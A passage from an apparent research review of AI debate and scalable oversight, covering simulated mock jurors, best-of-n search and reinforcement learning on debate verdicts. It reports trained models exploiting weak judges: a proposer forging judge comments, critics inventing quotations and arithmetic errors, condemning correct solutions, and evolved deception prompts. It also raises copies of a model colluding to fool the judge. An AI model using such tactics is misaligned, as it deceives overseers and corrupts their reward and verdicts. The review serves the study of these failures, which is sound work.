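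Testing arguments on mock jurors is close to the best-of-n procedure, with the jurors as the judge. It also solves several of the problems above, because the facts stay the same and the lawyers change only what they want to test. If a firm divides 1,200 people between two versions of an opening statement, it can detect a difference of about 6 percentage points in their votes at two standard errors. At $60 each, the jurors would cost at most $72,000. A criminal lawyer with five trials a year would need 240 years to get 1,200 jury verdicts, although a mock juror's vote after an hour is less informative than the verdict of 12 people who have sat through a trial and deliberated.

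*JuryBall*, a 2024 book by three trial lawyers, recommends this kind of testing and suggests that every case worth more than $500,000 will soon need it. In one of its examples, a victim of child sexual abuse in New Mexico was offered $15 million to settle. Online mock juries indicated that even a bad result at trial would be at least $77 million. The case went to trial, and the jury awarded $485 million. The example shows how testing can change a decision about whether to settle, but it is weak evidence that testing increased the award. The lawyers who wrote the book chose the example, and nobody knows what the same jury would have awarded after hearing an untested argument. The forecast was also only a lower limit, and the award was more than six times as large.

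Most of the people quoted in the Insurance Journal article have an interest on the other side, because insurers pay many of these awards and insurers' lawyers benefit if their clients spend more on similar tools. Some of their evidence is less alarming. In the Massachusetts trial where the plaintiff's lawyers had so much information about the jury, the jurors awarded less than 10% of what those lawyers asked for. The defence lawyer thought the plaintiff hadn't been very credible. A partner at a large defence firm said he couldn't claim that the new methods had changed the game completely.

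AI systems that play jurors make rehearsal even cheaper. In *Designing Persuasion*, James Yoon (2026), a trial lawyer and not the Albert Yoon who studied public defenders, writes that a legal team might once have held one or two mock trials before the real one, but can run dozens of rounds with AI jurors. He imagines a team that shows three openings to dozens of simulated jurors late in the evening. One group ignores the legal arguments but responds strongly to a story about trust, and the lawyers rewrite the opening by morning. Yoon presents this as a way to understand jurors better, and it may well be, but it would also help a lawyer whose client was in the wrong. His article gives no data on accuracy and carries a notice that it may count as advertising for lawyers.

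*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) presents JuryBench, a set of controversial criminal cases for testing how simulated jurors respond to defendants' emotional statements, and suggests that lawyers could use it to revise their trial strategies. The simulated jurors were slow to give up early impressions, and a defendant's statement could hurt as well as help. Both results match earlier findings in legal psychology. The simulation didn't include the discussion in which real jurors have to reach agreement.

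All of this is useful only if simulated jurors respond as people do. Reeves and Yeykelis (2026), in *The Future of Litigation Research*, report a public contest between 100 AI jurors and a human mock jury in Nashville. In the fictitious case, a woman injured on a night out sued a bar. The human jurors favoured the bar by 7 to 4. When the researchers drew 10,000 juries from the AI panel, the most common result was 7 to 5 for the bar. The humans and the AI jurors differed more on damages. The human jury would have awarded a little over $50,000 if it had had to award something, and the AI jurors about $200,000.

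The article calls this a tie, but one case can't show much. A system that favoured defendants in every case would have passed the same test. Also, only 23% of the simulated juries reached the most common AI result. Yeykelis runs Viewpoints.ai, the company whose software the contest demonstrated.

Independent tests have been less favourable. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) asked hundreds of people to rate how incriminating four pieces of evidence were, from 0 to 10. They then gave three AI models the same evidence and told them to answer as jurors with the same sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education as the participants.

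| | Average size of error | Average direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human group average | 2.03 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | not listed here |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | 0.81 too high |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | 2.34 too low |

The first row is a baseline showing how far individual people were from the average of all the human ratings. GPT-4.1 came fairly close to that baseline. The other two models did worse, and some models were less accurate when playing jurors with low incomes or less education. Newer models have replaced all three, so the sizes of these errors are probably out of date. Holland & Hart's *Should AI Jurors Assess Your Case?* quotes a 2025 analysis by Schweitzer and Salerno of commercial AI jurors in two cases. The products' predictions differed widely from human decisions, from each other, and even between runs of the same product.

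The direction of the errors matters most to a lawyer who uses simulated jurors to choose an argument, because adding jurors doesn't remove a consistent bias. A prosecutor who tested openings on Claude Sonnet 4 would have faced simulated jurors who found confessions much less incriminating than people do. The more openings the prosecutor tried, the more the choice of winner might depend on the model's peculiarities, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with small reward models.

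Better simulation would reduce this protection. Harrington and Stillwell trained an open model on their human participants' answers and found that it predicted people's ratings considerably more accurately. With an accurate enough simulated jury, a lawyer could test thousands of versions of an argument in a single case and present only the version that tested best to the real jurors.

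## Experiments that selected or tuned debaters to win

Many debate experiments select or tune debaters to win, much as a legal team tests its arguments on mock jurors. Researchers sample several arguments from a model and keep the most persuasive one, search for a better prompt, or tune the model on a fixed set of better and worse speeches. These methods use less compute than full reinforcement learning and give an early indication of whether verdicts become more accurate as debaters get better at winning.

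Most of the experiments measured judge accuracy. They assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, so neither debater proposed an answer and there was no proposal accuracy to measure. Julian Michael, who worked on several of the experiments, said in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that they had made the supervisor more accurate, when the goal was to improve the trained model's accuracy.

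Judge accuracy still gives a rough idea of what training would reward. Suppose a judge picks the right side in 76% of debates between equally skilled debaters. A debater that could choose its side would then win 76% of its debates by always defending right answers and 24% by always defending wrong ones, so being right gives it an advantage of 52 percentage points. For a judge with accuracy a, the advantage is 2a − 1. But this is an average across questions. If the judge's mistakes all fall on the same 24% of questions, training would teach the debater to give wrong answers to those questions.

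### Debates about a text the judge can't see

The early experiments mostly used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long stories. The debaters read the story, and the judge saw only their arguments. Software marked which quotations came from the story.

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic tested debaters based on Claude 2 that each wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Radhakrishnan selected the arguments that most raised the judge's confidence, and also trained the debaters with reinforcement learning for only 50 steps. Each method made the debaters more persuasive, and combining the two worked better still. Judge accuracy on held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on the correct answers during this time. For a given judge, stronger debaters had no strong effect on accuracy.

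In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clearer relationship between debaters' skill at winning and the judge's accuracy. They built 20 debaters from four language models, using best-of-n, which keeps the best of several arguments, and a method that revises an argument after criticism. They used a tournament to rate each debater on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead predicts a 64% chance of winning. Defending the right answer helped higher-rated debaters more than lower-rated ones, and the judge was more accurate when two copies of a higher-rated debater argued. When GPT-4-Turbo debaters kept the best of 16 arguments, the judge model was right 76% of the time, compared with 48% from the question alone. A judge that could read the story being asked about was right 92.5% of the time.

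Consultancy went the other way, with accuracy falling as consultants became more persuasive. This looks like strong evidence that an opponent turns persuasion towards the truth, but part of the contrast is arithmetic. Half of the consultants defended wrong answers. If the judge agrees with a share c of the consultants who are right and a share w of those who are wrong, its accuracy is

(c + 1 − w)/2

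A consultant that always wins makes c and w both 1, so accuracy must be 50%. According to Michael, the judge in this study believed consultants about 90% of the time. At that rate, accuracy can't exceed 60% however good the arguments are. Debate has no such ceiling, because one of the two debaters always loses.

The positive trend for debate also has two possible causes, stronger models and harder searching for good arguments. Khan and colleagues found that the underlying language model affected persuasiveness more than the amount of searching did. A stronger model both argues better and reads the story better, so much of the trend may come from comparing better models with worse ones. Long training, by contrast, pushes one model further and further towards a judge's preferences.

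The verified quotations matter too. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell.

### Tasks where nothing is hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all of them. When weaker judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering the question themselves. Stronger debaters raised judge accuracy, but by less than in the earlier work and mainly on tasks where a text was hidden from the judge.

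Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that judge accuracy hardly changed when debaters used a single argument instead of the best of four, which they called a mildly negative sign for debate training. The result is weak evidence either way, because they selected the argument that Gemini 1.5 Pro rated most persuasive instead of using the judge's own scores. The selection may therefore have done little to favor arguments that would persuade the judge.

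They also examined debates in which one debater defended the answer it would have given anyway, and the other had to oppose it. The judge was much better at rejecting wrong answers in these debates than when a consultant defended its own answer, but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. This setup is closer to how developers would use debate in training. But the researchers took each debater's answer from an earlier test without debate, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate would improve the answers.

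### Tuning a debater on verdicts

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) changed the debater's weights in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one in each pair more likely. The debater was Llama-3-8B, a small model, and the task was again QuALITY.

At each of the debater's turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers continued the debate from both. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in the speaker's side at the end. Ordinary preference tuning records only which response was better, but this version also used the size of the difference. If two speeches led to rewards r₁ and r₂, the tuned model was supposed to prefer the first with probability

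1 / (1 + exp(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

When the rewards are 0.7 and 0.5, the target is a preference of about 80% for the option with the higher reward. When they are 0.52 and 0.5, the target is about 53%, so small and possibly accidental differences have little influence.

Arnesen and colleagues tuned GPT-4-Turbo on earlier human verdicts and used it as the judge. Before tuning, it agreed with untrained consultants 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy to beat.

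After tuning, the debater's win rate against the other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. By the calculation above, that widened the advantage of being right by 8 points. The consultant's win rate also rose, from 36% to about half, but judge accuracy didn't improve. Since accuracy depends on c − w, this means the consultant's extra wins went about equally to right and wrong answers, which is a mild case of drift toward persuasion.

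The tuned debater also quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before tuning. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. GPT-4o, which hadn't been involved in the tuning, then judged the same models. Its verdicts ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge had, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that some of what they had learned worked only on the judge they trained against.

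The opponent seems to have helped, but not by refuting anything. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy:

| What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, defending one answer | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side, who never see each other's arguments | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

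Most of the improvement came from seeing the evidence for both answers. Single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, gave equally accurate verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent is useful during tuning because an unsupported speech looks worse beside a well-supported one. Irving and colleagues described a different mechanism, in which a debater wins by exposing a specific lie. Comparing how well speeches are supported may not stop a false argument that comes with plenty of real quotations.

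An earlier update on the project from NYU's Alignment Research Group reported the same rise in accuracy in comparison conditions without debate's distinctive features. The contrast with consultancy may therefore depend on details of the setup. The researchers also collected new speeches from the model only twice during tuning, so it had little opportunity to find a weakness in the judge, exploit it and then build on what it found.

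### Evolving prompts that persuade

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* used evolution to improve 35 debate prompts without changing the model's weights. The prompts belonged to seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, they competed in debates about QuALITY stories. The researchers discarded the less successful half of each family, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. In one family, the researchers kept the worst prompts instead, as a check on the method.

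In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model and ten questions, prompts with higher Elo ratings also had higher judge accuracy on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89. The deliberately bad prompts probably strengthen this correlation, because they lose debates and give the judge little useful information. Comparing only good prompts would better show what happens when already persuasive debaters become more persuasive.

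The researchers compared these prompts with others selected to help the judge find the right answer. Prompts selected for persuasion generally had a smaller gap between their accuracy on the training questions and on new ones. The largest difference, 13.9 points, came from an experiment with only three training questions. With 100 questions, the gaps were all below 3 points. A prompt with a small gap can still have low accuracy, because it may do equally badly on old and new questions.

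The order in which the families improved is more relevant to long training. In a run with 100 questions, the rationality prompts did best for most of the 20 generations, but the deception prompts overtook them in the last two. The deception family started with instructions such as "You lie" and "You invent data". Its later prompts told the debater to present itself as the leading authority and to stress that experts overwhelmingly agreed. One late change in a single run is weak evidence, but stopping at generation 18 would have missed it. The paper advises against selecting for persuasion alone because it can encourage deception.

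### Whether a weak judge can use a good critic

In training, the judge must label answers the proposer chose for itself. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and an accompanying paper, using newer models on programming, mathematics and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the answer was right. If the critic found no fault, it could agree with the proposer.

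Judge accuracy was measured with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. This matters because a judge who approves everything can look good if most answers are right. In one consultancy condition, such a judge would have had an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Debater / judge | Task | Answer alone | Answer defended by proposer | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
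| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Logic | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Logic | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Mathematics | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

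Elasky and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy in five of these eight cases. Debate clearly helped in only four when compared with a developer's obvious alternative, showing the judge the answer alone. In the gpt-oss mathematics case, debate beat consultancy only because the proposer's defence of its own answer had made the judge worse.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three successful pairings in the original paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate lowered the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how many right answers it rejected. The critic's first message produced nearly all the gain, and further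 exchanges added nothing.

It is unclear how much the successful judges really checked. In the paper's review of programming debates, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge did its own checking in 98% of cases, but that figure covers only correct verdicts. In the later post, this judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably errs on harder questions, which would explain some of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect the judge was mostly rubber-stamping the critic's opinion.

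A judge that copies the critic's opinion would be acceptable with an honest critic, but risky in training. The critic in these experiments was not rewarded for disagreeing. In a zero-sum game like DeepMind's, such a judge would reward the critic for attacking everything.

A commenter similarly objected that a critic who can agree is part of a better grading procedure rather than an opponent. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because it favours judges who split their verdicts more evenly. Elasky and colleagues replied with ordinary accuracy figures, which also improved in all five cases, by 2.5 to 10.9 points. This largely answers the worry about macro-F1. Elasky and colleagues accepted the objection about the critic and said the effect of optimization pressure was still an open question.

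### Searching through proposals, critiques and rebuttals

Among these experiments, only Arcadia Alignment's measured how proposal accuracy changes as the proposer gets better at winning. Its researchers replaced training with an extensive search, which worked like this for each question:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique.
2. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The proposer's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
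3. For each solution, the researchers calculate its average score against a critic that draws m critiques and keeps the most damaging.
4. They then calculate which solution a proposer would choose if it drew n solutions and kept the one with the highest of these averages.
5. An answer key or automatic checker shows how often the chosen solution is right.

Because all the arguments already exist, the researchers can vary n and m without generating new ones. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom in a pool of N, the chance that best-of-n selects it is

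(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance and one in the middle has about a 0.03% chance.

In an invented example, a judge scores solution A at 0.9 and solution B at 0.7 without critiques. After critiques, A falls to 0.3 because it contains a mistake that is easy to point out, while B falls only to 0.6. A proposer optimized against the judge alone would choose A, but one optimized against the judge and a critic would choose B. The critic therefore improves the proposer's answers even though it lowers the proposer's win rate.

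The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems; ARC-AGI-1, an easier predecessor of the puzzles above; and miniF2F, a set of theorems to prove in the programming language Lean. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet solved in more than 5% but no more than 60% of attempts. A full tree took about 52,500 calls to Sonnet and cost roughly $500 per question.

On the programming problems, optimizing the proposer against the judge alone raised the win rate but lowered proposal accuracy as n rose from 1 to 20. On ARC, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so a weak judge isn't always exploitable. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy on the programming problems, and lowered win rates and raised accuracy on the Lean proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and ARC, but lowered it on Lean.

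The improvement might have come from the extra reasoning in a longer transcript rather than from debate itself. To check this, the researchers let the proposer think for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and ARC, but extra thinking did better on Lean. Letting the judge reason before answering raised its accuracy when it saw only the proposal but made little difference otherwise.

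### Optimizing the critic

Arcadia Alignment found almost no difference in proposal accuracy between a critic that wrote one critique and a critic that kept the most damaging of ten, although a stronger critic should help more if a trained opponent prevents judge hacking. Optimizing the rebuttals also made little difference.

This doesn't show that training a critic is useless. With only 28 questions and a limited pool of arguments, the method could easily miss a small benefit, and the estimates became noisier as the search got stronger. The ordinary critic had also largely solved the problem, which left little to improve. The researchers suggest that a stronger critic might help once the proposer has learned to beat the ordinary one.

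A follow-up comment on the experiment distinguished averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques from searching for the most damaging critique. Averaging gives a steadier estimate of how good a solution is, and had a large effect. Searching added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. A single training debate has only one or a few critiques, so the proposer would get a noisier reward, although the noise would average out over many episodes.

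Results also differed between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, optimizing the critic helped because the better critiques worked through an example where the program failed. One of these problems was about a random walk on a tree with several arms of equal length. The program had to calculate the average number of moves needed to visit every point, starting from the centre. Sonnet had guessed a formula that fitted the only example in the question.

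For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. One critique also arrived at 6, called the match accidental and failed to show any error. The judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. A better-scoring critique said that the answer should be 4, and the proposer's score fell to zero. The researchers present this as a successful counterexample, but the correct answer is 5, because the first move always reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more moves on average. The critique was right that this case disproves the formula, but wrong about the answer.

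The verdict rewards that critique as much as a correct calculation. This doesn't harm the proposer here, because its solution is wrong. But if a confidently stated false number is enough to convince the judge, training could teach the critic to produce such numbers against correct programs too. Arcadia Alignment's instructions already forbade the critic to concede, even when the program was right.

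On another problem, optimizing the critic made the outcome worse. The program was wrong, but even the strongest critiques didn't include an input on which it failed. They consisted of vague objections and examples that the program handled correctly. When no critique contains the decisive fact, searching for the most damaging one selects for some other quality.

The debaters could not reason privately, which may have made the critics look worse than they would be in training. The critics often announced and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

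### Tricks that carry over from one question to the next

The most serious limit on best-of-n as a substitute for training is that it starts again with every question. In the earlier example, a trick that fools the judge every time appears in 1 argument in 1,000, so a pool of 50 solutions has only about a 5% chance of containing it. Training would make a winning trick more common, but best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, so the trick is just as rare on the next question. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect this kind of judge hacking.

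The search is also mild, since by the standard formula best-of-20 has a KL divergence of at most about 2, compared with about 10 for the largest search by Gao and colleagues. Arcadia Alignment hopes that the direction of the accuracy curve will carry over to training even if the amount of improvement doesn't. Some of its curves with a critic had begun to bend downwards by the end, which might be an early sign of drift.

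Arcadia Alignment describes good results in this kind of search as necessary but not sufficient for training to succeed. "Necessary" may be too strong, because best-of-n can only choose among critiques the model already writes, while a trained critic might learn to find a failing input that none of the 50 sampled critiques contained.

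## Reinforcement learning on debate verdicts

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning can show what happens when a trick that wins one debate becomes more likely in later ones. Three research teams published such experiments in 2026 and got different results. In Google DeepMind's experiment, an opponent largely stopped the proposer from exploiting the judge. In a second, smaller experiment, the proposer's answers improved while the critic learned to mislead the judge. In the third, neither side learned much.

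### DeepMind's three conditions

Kenton and colleagues began every run from the same policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class that had already learned from example responses. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both models are now old. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Half the problems were for training and half for measuring progress. The researchers compared three ways of producing the reward:

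1. **No opponent.** The judge reads the proposer's solution and votes on it.
2. **Debate.** The judge also reads a short critique before voting.
3. **True answers.** An automatic checker compares the final answer with the answer key, and no judge is involved. This gives a rough ceiling for the other two.

They ran the first condition three times, debate four times with different word limits or instructions for the critic, and the third condition once.

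Besides accuracy, they tracked how well the judge told right solutions from wrong ones, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects. FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions that the judge accepts and rejects. In this invented example, 70 of 100 solutions are right:

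| The judge accepts | Proposer's win rate | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 right, 10 wrong | 75% | 85% | 0.63 |
| 69 right, 25 wrong | 94% | 74% | 0.29 |
| 35 right, 2 wrong | 37% | 63% | 0.41 |

A proposer that has learned to fool the judge would produce something like the second row, and a critic that has learned to do so would produce something like the third. The MCC falls in both cases.

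### With no opponent, the proposer forged the verdict

In training without an opponent, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked early and then fell and the judge's MCC declined steadily, a clear sign that training had drifted toward persuading the judge.

The proposer had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. About 90% of its outputs contained them 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. Although the judge's weights never changed, its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it often just repeated the proposer's steps and accepted unjustified claims.

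Testing the judge on ordinary solutions beforehand would probably have missed this weakness, because ordinary solutions don't contain forged remarks from the judge. In that respect the result fits Yudkowsky's argument. But he was worried about arguments that work for reasons nobody understands, and this trick was crude enough that a person reading the solutions could recognize it.

### With an opponent, accuracy held up

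In debate, the judge's MCC stayed steady for much longer. Accuracy rose more slowly than without an opponent, but it levelled off instead of falling. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without an opponent and 77.3% with true answers. Debate therefore closed this share of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

The gain in peak accuracy is only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate really has the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident. Their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, when the problem's difficulty affects all of them.

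The levelling off matters more than the peak, because the researchers used the answer key to find each run's peak. A developer without a key wouldn't know when accuracy had started to fall, and might well train past that point. Training too long did little harm with debate.

The win rate can stay steady while both debaters improve at the same pace, so the researchers checked for progress by pairing each proposer with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer made consistent progress for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycle Irving and colleagues described, in which honest debaters forget how to refute lies.

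The proposer trained more slowly in the debate runs than in the runs without an opponent, which complicates the comparison. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. By a rough count, each update therefore trained the proposer about an eighth as much. Some of debate's stability might reflect this slower training. That is probably not the whole explanation, because other debate runs did go wrong when the judge was weaker or when the critic had no length limit.

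### What happened without word limits

In preliminary experiments with no word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. In a post about the paper, Kenton and colleagues add that accuracy collapsed. The word limits that prevented this applied only to the visible critique, so the critic could still reason privately at any length.

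The successful result therefore depended on finding one of the judge's biases and blocking it by hand. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. Their post suggests that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something prevents it. This is close to Yudkowsky's view. The main disagreement is over whether an opposing debater can prevent it, and in these experiments one could do so only with a word limit.

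The answer key also made the problem easier to recognize. Without one, if a critic wins nearly every debate, the proposals might be bad. Critiques that kept getting longer would suggest that something else was wrong, but a subtler bias might not leave such an obvious clue.

The critic pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, but even with the limits it also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. Many critiques used bold type and capitals, or told the judge that a catastrophic flaw left no choice but to reject the solution. The 150-word limit may also leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

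Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. A prosecutor might be a closer comparison, since this critic only attacks. They accept that the critic may lie, because users will see only the proposer's first answer and developers will discard the rest of the debate. This is a reasonable way to judge the answers, but the same weights play both parts, so developers keep the critic even after discarding its critiques.

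The judge's task was also harder than necessary because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. Even if the critic exposed a bad step, the answer might still be right, and the judge might have to solve the problem to find out. This removes some of the advantage Irving and colleagues hoped for, that a judge would only need to check one small disputed point.

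### A weaker judge and an extra turn

In another set of runs, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They compared runs with no opponent, with a single critique, and with a critique followed by the proposer's rebuttal.

| | Standard judge | Weakened judge |
|---|---|---|
| No opponent | Proposer exploits the judge | Proposer exploits the judge faster |
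| Critique | Verdicts stay fairly reliable | Better than no opponent, but much less reliable than with the standard judge |
| Critique and rebuttal | No advantage over a critique alone (preliminary runs) | Most reliable of the three |

With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as it was under the standard judge with only a critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge gets worse may matter more for maintaining accuracy than how good it is initially. This fits the distinction between random errors, which stay at a constant rate, and systematic errors, which training can multiply.

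The debates themselves were less encouraging, because the critic relied mostly on bluffing when it had the last word. It routinely made up direct quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. Software marked genuine quotations in the earlier experiments on QuALITY stories, but this judge had no such marking. The critic's valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes.

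Adding a rebuttal didn't make the critic honest, and the proposer answered with bold type, capitals and accusations of its own. But the judge focused more on the mathematics, and the proposer's original solutions were better. An extra turn can evidently improve the reward even when neither debater argues well.

### When the prompt and the reward disagree

Kenton and colleagues also told the proposer to give a wrong final answer. At first it complied. Its solutions made unexplained leaps or ended in answers that didn't follow from its own working, and it sometimes revealed the instruction. After training, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as in the ordinary runs. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than persuading the judge to accept a wrong answer.

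This happened even without an opponent, so it isn't specific to debate. With no opponent, the proposer first learned to disregard the instruction, which took about 20% of training under the weakened judge, and then learned to exploit the judge. Accuracy later in training held up better with an opponent.

The reward had the opposite effect on the critic. The default prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" and instructed it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, when it behaved the same way as a critic prompted to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution. Training had overridden both an instruction to deceive and an instruction to be honest, and in both cases the policy ended up doing what the judge rewarded.

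The critic invented arithmetic errors when the researchers told it to mislead the weakened judge, and training didn't correct this because the judge accepted them. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as usual.

Overriding a prompt is a mild test, because a model that had acquired deceptive aims during earlier training might be much harder to change. Kenton and colleagues left that case for later work. They also note that debate only works if both debaters are trying to win. Two copies of a model that already had other aims might cooperate to fool the judge, although the game gives neither a higher reward for doing so.

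### Remedies that failed

Four other remedies did no better than training without an opponent, and some did worse:

- **Comparing two solutions.** The judge saw two solutions to the same problem and chose one, in the hope that a right solution would expose a wrong one. The proposer exploited the judge even faster, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness.
- **Numbered steps.** The proposer had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one by one. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.
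- **Allowing draws.** In preliminary runs, debates that could end in a draw did no better than the baseline.
- **A frozen critic.** A critic that didn't learn was also no better than having no critic, again in preliminary runs.

Comparison does sometimes help. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found that it resisted reward hacking better than separate scores when they trained models to investigate other models. The numbered steps were also a weaker version of William_S's proposal, in which the rater would judge each step without seeing the earlier ones. In the version tested, the judge saw the whole solution and had to decide whether the final answer was right.

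The frozen-critic runs matter most for the dispute over whether opponents need to be trained. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n search, however, an ordinary critic worked about as well as an optimized one. These results could both be right. The best-of-n proposer never carried a trick from one question to the next, so the critic had nothing new to adapt to. A proposer in training can keep refining a trick until a frozen critic no longer catches it. This explanation is tentative because the frozen-critic runs were preliminary and used a separate model as critic.

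Another experiment examined what limits a trained critic. The researchers froze the proposer and used the answer key to reward the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. It could recognize many mistakes but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or changed too little from its initial assessment. This counts against the hope that a critic that knows the right answer will usually be able to convince the judge of it.

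### A critic that condemned everything

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic did learn to exploit the judge. The policy was the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from the harder levels of MATH, an older set of competition problems. In the longer of two kinds of debate, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied, and the critic spoke last.

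Proposal accuracy on new problems rose throughout training. With the weak judge, it ended up higher than without an opponent but lower than with true answers as the reward, much as supporters of debate would hope. But after about 50 updates, the judge became far less accurate in the longer debates, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

The critic learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, usually as incomplete or lacking a proper proof. In the longer debates, it also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then declare the solution wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. These tactics swayed the weak judge. They also swayed a stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters, but more slowly.

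The proposer could still improve if the judge kept rejecting wrong answers more often than right ones, as in the earlier example of a critic with its own trick.

The evidence is preliminary. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the condition without an opponent. Debate improved the answers more, but accuracy also rose without an opponent. The conditions ended up close together with the stronger judge, which was almost always right at the start. The researchers attributed the critic's behaviour mainly to the rules, which always rewarded it for a rejection and gave it the last word.

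### Agents that barely changed

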